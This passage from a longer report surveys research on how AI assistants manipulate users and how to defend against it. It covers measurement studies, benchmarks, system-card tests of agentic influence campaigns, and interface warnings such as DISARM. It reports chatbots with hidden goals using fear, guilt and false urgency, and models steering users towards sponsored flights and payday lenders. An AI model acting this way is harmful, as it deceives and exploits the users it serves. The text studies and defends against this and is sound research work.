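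Velez and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect. People who received the assistant's passing remarks moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, which would give roughly 40,000 to 190,000 votes. Their social media test, where people were already discussing the subject, suggests a shift nearly half as large as the open conversation's, or about 90,000 to 470,000 votes. Spread across the United States, this many votes would rarely change a result, but they could decide a close race if enough of them were in a decisive state.

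These figures assume that no other assistant favors the opposing candidate. If rival assistants with 30 million users pushed just as hard for that candidate, they would cancel out the first assistant's effect on 30 million of its users, and the totals would fall by 60%.

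## How manipulation is measured

Evaluators measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much an interaction changes what people believe or do compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm.

The second proxy, efficacy, is loose because it also counts people who change their minds after hearing good reasons. It also has to be measured on people, which is slow and expensive, whereas a developer can measure propensity from transcripts before releasing a model. If models that used more manipulative tactics reliably changed more minds, developers could skip most of the human experiments.

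### Calculating the two quantities

Evaluators measure propensity as the share of replies that contain at least one manipulative tactic. If the savings assistant writes 200 replies and 30 of them contain fearmongering, false urgency or a similar tactic, its propensity is 15%. Evaluators can also calculate propensity for a single tactic by counting only the replies that contain it.

Some studies report efficacy as the average number of points by which beliefs shifted. Others count how many people took a particular action and report an odds ratio. Suppose 100 people talk to the savings assistant and 60 of them choose Fund A, while another 100 people read a leaflet and 40 choose it.

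- The odds of choosing Fund A after the conversation are 60 to 40, or 1.5.
- The odds after the leaflet are 40 to 60, or about 0.67.
- The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25.

An odds ratio of 1 means that the outcome was equally common in both groups. If the outcome occurs in 60% of one group and 40% of the other, it is 1.5 times as likely in the first group, but the odds ratio is 2.25, which is easy to misread as "2.25 times as likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages when the outcome is rare, and the difference grows as the outcome becomes more common.

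### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured both quantities for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants rated an opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated the opinion again. About a third learned by turning over information cards, and the others talked to the model for at least five turns.

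The cards were one-sided too. In the finance studies, for example, participants saw three points in favour of one fund and three against its rival. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a conversation relative to slanted reading material. An odds ratio of 1 means the model was as persuasive as the cards, so it may still have influenced participants.

In both groups that talked to the model, it had a hidden goal, such as moving the participant's money into the riskier fund. The researchers told one version to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave the other version only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

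People who started neutral or on the model's side counted as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. Those who started on the other side counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs are a bit crude, since moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but moving from 10 to 45 doesn't.

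Participants then had two chances to act, one of them free and the other at some cost:

- In the policy studies, they could sign a petition, and donate part of a bonus of $3 (or the local equivalent) to a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser about using their chosen strategy with their own savings, and invest an extra bonus of about $1 in it.
- In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser, and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

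The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The odds ratios are for the model instructed to use tactics, relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a goal and tactics | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
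| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
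| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

In finance, both versions of the model beat the cards on every measure except requests for an adviser. In policy, both changed more beliefs and got more signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations wasn't significant. In health, the only significant gain over the cards was in flipped beliefs, and only when the model was told to use tactics. The version with just a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

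People's actions changed less than their beliefs. In the finance studies, the share of people who reversed their beliefs was 30 percentage points higher with the model with tactics than with the cards, but the share who invested their bonus was only 10 points higher.

### Why the model looked weak on health

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it dull and led it to stick closely to its instructions. Participants' ratings support this. On a five-point scale, they rated the model given only a hidden goal 2.8 for its knowledge of health, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy. They also found it more repetitive on health.

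The researchers' other explanation is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. They presented these cards as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards claimed to summarise search results. The health cards strengthened 58% of the beliefs they could have strengthened, compared with only 17% for the finance cards.

The odds ratios depend heavily on the control group. When the model used its tactics, it strengthened beliefs in 59% of the relevant participants in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance, the reverse of the order suggested by the odds ratios. For flipped beliefs, finance still ranks first, but health ranks second and policy last. The low odds ratios for health therefore don't show that people are hard to influence about their health, since a glowing review from a supposed fellow patient may work about as well as a chatbot.

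None of the nine studies had a group that talked to a chatbot that had no goal. Some of the effect in finance could therefore come from being able to ask questions about an unfamiliar subject, which makes any explanation more convincing.

### Differences between countries

The outcomes varied by country on every measure in every subject. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in five of 12. (The paper's text gives a different count for the British and American comparisons, but its table of results has 12.)

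Indian participants were less likely than British and American participants to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to sign, donate, ask for advice or pay. Whether they seem harder or easier to influence therefore depends on whether a study measures beliefs or actions.

These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including those who only read the cards. They show that Indian participants acted more readily in this kind of study, but not that they were more susceptible to AI. The value of the bonus and people's familiarity with online surveys may also have differed between countries. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a test on Americans applies everywhere.

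### Counting tactics

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning an outside group;
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them;
- making users doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- social pressure;
- false urgency or scarcity.

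At least one manipulative tactic was found in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. The second figure is more worrying than it looks because nobody had asked that model to use tactics, and because the figure is a rate per reply. If the tactics were spread at random, more than a third of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. They probably cluster, so the true share is likely to be lower.

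The judge is reliable only in clear cases. It was right 95% of the time on examples that experts had labelled as obvious. On a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged, it matched ordinary people's labels 57% of the time. Experts and ordinary people agreed with each other no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.05 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The alpha between the experts and the judge was 0.15. People evidently disagree about when a moral argument becomes a guilt trip, and improving the judge can't resolve that disagreement.

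The judge flagged 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model's only job was to help, so it doesn't find manipulation everywhere. The same judge scored both groups, so the large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is unlikely to be an artefact.

In the policy conversations, the model used tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but its results changed little. It flipped 49% of beliefs with the instruction and 46% without it, and won signatures from 40% of participants with it and 39% without it. Neither difference was significant. Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics had no detectable effect on harmful choices either. In finance and health, the instruction did improve some of the belief results, but the researchers didn't count tactics there.

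The model was less likely to succeed in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change beliefs where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. Guilt trips may not have caused these failures, since a model may resort to guilt because the user is already resisting. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

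Users' ratings could not replace counting instances of manipulation. In the policy domain, people rated the model as equally helpful whether or not it was instructed to manipulate them (4.2 out of 5), and only slightly less balanced when it was (3.5 instead of 3.7).

A developer could therefore train a model to stop using guilt trips and scare stories without making it any less able to sell Fund A. That would still be worth doing, because those tactics wrong people even when they fail. But a low propensity score is little help in predicting how many people will buy the fund.

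### PUPPET and everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a framework for judging first whether an influence is manipulative and then whether it benefits the user. The first judgement depends on how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness and how closely it targets the individual. Because benefit is judged separately, the framework allows for manipulation towards good ends. The paper also reports an experiment that includes a chatbot with no hidden aim.

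The researchers recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each picked an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a prosocial one or none. In each case, half the participants got a version that had their personal profile, which made six groups.

The harmful aims were to make users depend on the chatbot, overwork, reveal personal data, spend money or adopt a particular worldview. Each had a prosocial counterpart. For instance, the chatbot would point a lonely user towards people who could help instead of encouraging the user to rely on it. Participants rated a statement related to the aim from 0 to 100, both before and after the conversation. The table gives the average shift in points, with positive numbers for shifts towards the aim.

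| Hidden aim | Without a profile | With a profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The chatbots with harmful aims moved people by about ten points, and the others hardly moved them. Profiles made no significant difference, which fits the large British experiments on political persuasion.

Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but their experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o argues better for bad causes than for good ones. Most people probably already agree that rest matters or that friends are worth keeping, so a chatbot that argues for these things has less room to raise their ratings than one that argues for something harmful. The researchers mention this ceiling.

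Across all six groups, the average shift was only 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22. The median was close to zero, so roughly half of the participants didn't move towards the aim at all. Some people changed their minds a lot and others moved the opposite way, which the average doesn't show.

One of the paper's main comparisons is unreliable. The paper reports an average shift of 5.8 points for the four groups with a hidden aim, significantly more than the 1.4 points for the two groups without one. But the four groups were about the same size, so their combined average should be close to the mean of their separate averages, which is about 4.2. The overall average of 3.3 is also consistent with 4.2. With that figure, the difference would fall just short of significance. The contrast between harmful aims and everything else is much larger and doesn't depend on the 5.8 figure.

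### Predicting belief shifts from a transcript

Evaluators would need fewer experiments if software could estimate from a transcript how far someone's beliefs had moved. Shen and colleagues first tried existing frameworks for detecting manipulation, including some built on film dialogue and courtroom transcripts. None correlated well with the actual shifts in belief. This is not very surprising, since threats in a film have little in common with a chatbot's mild suggestion to check in more often.

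They then gave four language models the transcript and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Average predicted shift (actual: 3.3) | Typical error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 21.3 |

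(The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

These correlations are well above chance, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Predicting the average shift for everyone, without reading the transcripts, would give a typical error of about 22 points, and even GPT-4o's error was only a tenth smaller. Giving the models the participants' demographics and personality scores helped DeepSeek a little and the other models hardly at all.

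According to the paper's abstract, models systematically underestimate belief shifts. In the results, GPT-4o underestimated them, as did DeepSeek when it had the personal data, but Gemini and Llama overestimated them. All four models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

Predictions of this quality could help an evaluator choose which conversations to examine first, but they can't establish that a particular person was swayed. Better predictions would also help manipulators choose the most persuasive reply, a technique Hackenburg and colleagues used in their research.

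### Benchmarks, simulated users and model judges

A developer can't run an experiment with thousands of people every time it adjusts a model, so it needs cheaper tests. Many of these are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run on any model. Akbulut and colleagues describe several. DarkBench checks replies to single prompts for manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and attempts to keep the user online. MACHIAVELLI measures the trade-off between earning rewards and behaving ethically, and counts deception, manipulation and power-seeking. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects their behavior.

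DarkBench is good at detecting habits that show up straight away, such as a chatbot asking users to stay. It will miss manipulation spread over several replies that are each harmless on their own, as when an assistant asks a widow about her loneliness on Monday and brings up an investment fund on Thursday. MACHIAVELLI can show that a model will manipulate when doing so helps it reach its goal, but the model may behave differently with a real customer than in an artificial environment. Neither benchmark includes human participants, so neither can measure whether a model changes people's beliefs.

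Having a second model play the user lets evaluators run longer conversations and try things that would be unethical with people. Akbulut and colleagues did this for the policy topics, with simulated users who varied in how much they knew and how strongly they resisted. The judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies from the model told to use them and 22.3% of replies from the model given only a goal. Both rates were more than double those in conversations with real people, probably because the simulated users behaved differently. The simulations still ranked the two versions correctly, so they may be good enough for comparing models.

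| Test | What it measures well | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-prompt benchmarks, such as DarkBench | Blatant habits, cheaply and repeatably | Influence that builds over a conversation |
| Benchmarks with rewards, such as MACHIAVELLI | Willingness to manipulate when it pays | Behaviour towards real users |
| Simulated users | Long or risky conversations | How people talk, resist and change their minds |
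| Model judges | Clear tactics in large numbers of transcripts | Borderline tactics, and slanted but accurate advice |
| Experiments with people | Changes in belief and small actions | Rare harms, high stakes and slow effects |

Most of the tests that are easy to run miss selective advice. For example, a savings assistant that describes Fund A's strengths at length and those of rival funds in one flat sentence uses none of the eight tactics on Google's list. In the online bookshop, this kind of imbalance was closely associated with success.

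### Comparing influence with deliberation

Most efficacy tests count any change of mind as a sign of danger, although people often ask for advice because they want to change their minds. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, compares the influence of language models with the results of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. The change shows roughly how people's opinions shift when they think an issue through.

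According to Shen and colleagues, Hewitt's team ran a randomised experiment with 4,088 Americans on 65 policy proposals and found that AI models changed opinions in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls had. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary political conversations with AI. Evaluators can also use deliberative polls as a standard for judging a model's influence, since no useful adviser could meet a standard of "no influence".

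A weakness of the standard is that it measures people's final views but not how they reached them. If deliberation makes people favour a policy, a model that frightens them into supporting it would pass. A model could also match the polls on average while badly misleading some users in one direction and others in the opposite direction.

Deliberative polls, in which a representative sample discusses an issue, don't exist for most of the questions people ask an assistant. For a private decision, like whether a particular widow should buy Fund A, an evaluator would need another standard, such as what similar users choose after talking to an adviser with nothing to sell.

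### What developers report

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. The three largest American developers test for rather different things.

Anthropic tests whether a model could run a covert influence operation. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary, describes the first version of this test, from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gets tools for a simulated social media platform and has to carry out a whole campaign despite moderators and opponents. In one scenario it has to fake a grassroots movement that discourages people from voting. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced safety training, to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

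A high score on this test reflects skill at organising a campaign against outsiders. It doesn't show whether the model manipulates its own users.

Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run an operation by itself, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic added that the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be distinguished.

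In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the helpful-only version's ability above that of Opus 5 and slightly below that of Mythos 5.1. It also reported that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer test conversations about influence operations. The second result matters more to the public in the short run because it concerns the safeguards and not just the underlying ability.

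Google tests direct influence on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation as one of four risk domains, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its model testing on the evaluations by Akbulut and colleagues. Of the three, Google comes closest to measuring the savings assistant's effect on a customer. However, the published results are for a model from November 2025 and may not hold for its successors.

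OpenAI's system cards focus more on honesty about the model's own work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, with tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The second test sounds similar to the failed booking tool in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses severe risks in three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), which do not include manipulation.

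Readers can't tell from these cards which company's assistant is least manipulative. A model could be honest about a broken search tool, refuse to run fake accounts, and still follow a system prompt instruction to push a sponsored fund.

### Long relationships, voice, memory and real stakes

Nearly all of these tests use a single typed conversation. Among studies of hidden persuasion, the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is a rare exception, but it tracked only one political topic, which seldom came up. Kirk and colleagues studied attachment for a month but did not give the model a commercial objective. Neither study tested what happens when an assistant acquires such an objective after someone has confided in it for two years.

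Tests of personalisation are similarly limited because they use questionnaire profiles. These contain someone's age and personality scores, while an assistant with memory may have stored what that person regrets and whom they trust. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they didn't test voice or video. A voice can sound hurt or hesitant, and a judge that reads only a transcript would miss this.

Researchers cannot ethically let a manipulative agent put someone's pension at risk, so participants in the Google studies could lose a few dollars at most. People may be more careful with large sums, which would make the experiments overstate the danger. But the experiments could also understate it, because someone who is ill, grieving or in debt may be less careful than a paid volunteer.

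Slow influence would be the hardest to detect. Suppose an assistant mentions Fund A favourably once a fortnight, and each mention raises the user's rating of the fund by half a point out of 100. No single reply contains a recognisable tactic, so the assistant's propensity score is zero. If people's ratings vary as much as they did in the PUPPET experiment, researchers would need about 30,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the effect of one mention. The user would see 26 mentions in a year, and nobody knows whether their effects would mostly fade or add up to 13 points.

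## Protecting users during a conversation

Protection has to work within the conversation, because someone getting savings advice from an assistant can't run a trial with thousands of people to find out whether it is steering them. The model can refuse to manipulate, the interface can show what the model is doing, and the user or a second agent can check the advice.

### What the model will do

A developer can stop some manipulation before it reaches the user. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-4o recommended an overpriced sponsored flight in 45% of trials, and a system prompt telling it to serve only the customer's interest reduced this to 26%. But operators can leave out both instructions.

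Protection that operators can't remove has to come from the model's training, and it was missing in another of the paper's tests. The system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 replies, and ten open-source models did so in 96% of theirs. The researchers counted keywords, so a few of these replies may have been warnings. The two OpenAI models are old, but some of the others came out in 2026. A model that promotes payday lenders to someone in financial distress would probably promote Fund A too.

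### Labels that name the source

Even if a model manipulates, the interface can warn the user. The simplest warning is that they are talking to an AI. EU law has required chatbot providers to make this clear since August 2026.

Labeling messages as AI-generated does very little to reduce their persuasiveness. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than a plain one.

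*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plain label in live conversations. The 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It was given the most effective instructions from the large British persuasion experiments.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 |
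| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warnings on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is good evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so the label removes much of the image's value as evidence. The soundness of an argument about housing policy doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a label gives readers less reason to doubt it.

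### Labels that name the motive

Persuasion fell by half when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also quoted the chatbot's instructions to participants. The instructions specified the position it would argue for and its method, and required it to hide its goal. Participants who saw these instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

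Users who know an AI's motive can better judge which way its advice may be biased. Someone who knows only that an AI savings assistant recommended Fund A can't tell whether the recommendation is too favourable or too cautious. If they also know that recommending Fund A earns a commission, they can discount the praise and ask what the assistant has left out about competing funds.

Revealing that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have mattered too. The researchers presented the chatbot to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no label had a fair idea of its goal. The full disclosure added the details, but some people may have reacted mainly to the concealment, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A bland notice that the operator "may earn a commission" could therefore achieve much less.

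The online bookshop experiment gives some support to this. Salvi and colleagues found no significant benefit from their warning and "Sponsored" labels, which would have removed only about a third of the assistant's persuasive effect even at the favourable end of the margin of error.

Disclosure can also backfire, whether a person or an AI model reads it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. In *TourMart* (2026), a study of commission steering by AI travel agents, a Llama model acting for the traveller accepted every offer in some settings after reading a supposedly neutral disclosure.

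### How DISARM exposes tactics

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, a chat interface that identifies manipulation as it happens. It works in four steps:

1. After the agent's third reply, a notice interrupts the conversation to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and tags earlier replies that used a tactic.
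2. After a short tutorial, a small tag appears under each new reply that uses a tactic.
3. A user who clicks on a tagged reply sees the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be affecting them, and the hidden incentive it may serve.
4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label shows how many replies used tactics, which incentives they served, and what a healthier assistant would have done.

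If the savings assistant dwelt on the user's fear of being poor in old age, the tag would read "emotional". Clicking the tag would highlight the frightening sentence and link it to an incentive to make the user spend money.

The researchers revised this design after interviewing twelve people, who talked to a manipulative agent through an early version and then reviewed the conversation with a researcher. Participants liked tags attached to the messages, but found a permanent side panel of tactics overwhelming and rarely used it. They also wanted few interruptions, and details only on request. The researchers dropped the panel and kept one compulsory notice, which they delayed so that people could finish reading the reply. They also made the agent subtler, because many participants had noticed the manipulation without help. All twelve came from the researchers' own networks and had or were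 studying for a degree, so other users may find the explanations harder to follow.

### The experiment with 488 people

Smith and colleagues then recruited 488 Americans and randomly assigned 238 of them to use DISARM. Each participant chose a topic from a short list of statements they had rated low for belief and confidence, then sent seven to ten messages to an agent with a hidden harmful objective. For example, the agent might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

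| | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief shift towards the agent's objective, out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trusted the agent's intentions, out of 7 | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rated the agent ethical, out of 7 | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Rated the agent capable, out of 7 | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Rated the advice biased, out of 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Planned to act on some of the advice, out of 7 | 4.24 | 3.23 |

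The belief shift was 78% smaller with DISARM. People's intention to act on the advice fell less than their opinion of the agent's ethics, so some may have distrusted the agent but still found its suggestions useful.

DISARM users also became less trusting of AI assistants in general. After the researchers told everyone about the manipulation, DISARM users' belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind was 0.43 points lower than at the start, compared with 0.06 points lower in the other group. This may be healthy scepticism, but it could also make people less willing to listen to an honest assistant.

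### Sixteen ways of responding

The researchers sorted the DISARM users' 1,927 messages into 16 kinds of response. Two of these, carrying on normally and giving a short reply, show little or no resistance.

| Type of response | Share of messages | What users did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No resistance | 40.5% | Carried on normally; gave a short, passive reply |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | Questioned the logic; explained why the advice didn't fit their life or values; gave a counterexample; asked for proof |
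| Redirecting the agent | 24.0% | Asked for specifics; refused a suggestion; asked for other views; told it to drop a line of argument |
| Showing feelings | 7.0% | Expressed disbelief; expressed discomfort; responded with hostility |
| Challenging the motive | 4.6% | Pointed out a pattern of bias; asked if it was manipulating them; ordered it to stop |

(Some messages fit more than one type.)

Users disputed the agent's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards its objective (a correlation of 0.28), but people who already disagreed were probably more likely to argue. The count includes messages sent before the first warning, so it understates how often people resisted afterwards. The researchers didn't classify the other group's messages, so it's impossible to tell how much of the resistance DISARM caused.

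### What DISARM could not know

In this experiment, the agent chose at most one tactic and one incentive from a list before writing each reply, and the interface displayed its choices, so DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation. The operator of the savings assistant would have no reason to share such a plan, and a model that learned to manipulate in training might not have one.

Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone but gave up, which is further evidence that text detectors are weak. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labeled the same 100 replies, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs (kappa, a measure of agreement, was at most 0.11, where 0 is chance).

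Even a perfect text detector could not tell whether an operator earns a commission on what the model recommends. A model could produce the same frightening sentence about pensions because the operator earns money from a particular fund or because the model learned the phrase by accident. To identify the operator's objective, the interface would need the system prompt, the operator's contracts or a pattern across many conversations.

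The researchers also didn't test DISARM on an honest agent, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from people recognizing particular tactics and how much came from distrust of a chatbot that carried a warning. Tags placed at random might have produced some of the same effect.

False warnings can make people less receptive to accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 truthfully corrected economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning made the correction 28% less effective. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Warnings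 that named a hostile party reduced persuasion significantly more than one about bias in general, so naming a motive can lead people to discount even sound advice.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations about savings are manipulative, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 manipulative conversations and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) suggests labelling only clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links, with a note that a commercial connection doesn't make an answer incorrect. That would avoid many false warnings about honest assistants, but would miss a commission that appears only in a private contract.

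### Warnings beforehand and corrections afterwards

A general warning before the conversation doesn't require a detector. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may emphasise one side of an issue, and found that it offered some protection. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that a warning helped in a simulated medical task, where people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. But they could compare the AI's answer with the sample in front of them.

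Another experiment supports warning people at the moment of manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with an assistant that followed a manipulative script. A separate agent monitored the chat. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% when the monitor alerted them as the tactics appeared. When they also had to write a response to each alert, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other rates. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, but with only about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

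Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and the successful alerts didn't significantly change that share. Evidently, people can become more careful about advice without being able to say what is wrong with it.

Correcting users after a conversation helps less if they have already acted, and may also be less effective than warning them during it. When Smith and colleagues revealed the agent's hidden incentive at the end, the ordinary chat group's score for planning to act on its advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 out of 7. DISARM users already scored 3.23 before they heard the full explanation.

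### What the user or a second agent can check

Users can protect themselves by changing what they ask for. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the ten open-source models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The researchers tested four additions to the user's request.

| Addition to the request | Sponsored recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
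| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The most effective request included a rule as well as a table. Because the sponsored flight cost about twice as much, a rule to pick the cheapest would exclude it even without the table. Funds are harder to compare, because the cheapest may not suit the user. A table of fees and risks would still help, but the assistant could omit rival funds.

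A second agent that works only for the user could look for those missing funds. It could read the fund managers' documents, search for cheaper alternatives, and ask a model the same question without the operator's system prompt. This seems more promising than searching the conversation for tactics, because the agent doesn't have to decide when concern about someone's pension becomes fearmongering. A monitor like AI Watchdog could work alongside it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that a future version could run on the user's device and keep the conversation private.

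The second agent also needs the right incentives. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing agents as fiduciaries, which must act in a person's best interests as a guardian does for a child. Such an agent would not use what people tell it in ways that harm them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) adds that a fiduciary should disclose conflicts of interest and, where possible, remove them. If the second agent earned a commission on Fund B, it too would have a reason to sell to the user. Other agents can also influence a protective agent, as Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence*.

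### The savings conversation with each defence

Suppose the assistant plays on the user's fear of poverty, describes Fund A accurately and at length, and never mentions that Fund B is similar but cheaper.

| Defence | What the user would see | What could still slip past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model trained to be accurate | Correct fees for Fund A | The omission of Fund B |
| An AI label | A fact they already knew | The fear, the omission and the commission |
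| Disclosure of the motive | The commission on Fund A | How it shaped the advice, or a false disclosure |
| DISARM-style tags | A warning beside the frightening sentence | The omission, and the commission unless the operator reveals it |
| A general warning beforehand | A reminder that advice can be one-sided | Which side this assistant favours |
| A comparison table | Fund A beside the rivals the assistant lists | Fund B, if the assistant leaves it out |
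| A second agent | Fund B and its fees | Anything missing from the second agent's own sources |
| A correction afterwards | What the assistant hid | A purchase the user can't reverse |

Disclosing the motive and using a second agent work well together, because a user who knows about the commission has a reason to get the advice checked, and the second agent can find Fund B.

Neither would help much against slow influence, such as a favourable mention of Fund A once a fortnight. A user who hadn't asked for a recommendation would have no reason to request a table or consult a second agent. A notice about the commission could stay on the screen, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

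## Laws, company rules and proposed duties

Users can question an assistant's advice, but they can't make the operator reveal its contracts or the developer change its training, as governments can. The European Union, some US states and China have rules relevant to manipulation by AI, and the largest developers have published their own, but few of these rules would clearly stop the savings assistant.

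### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

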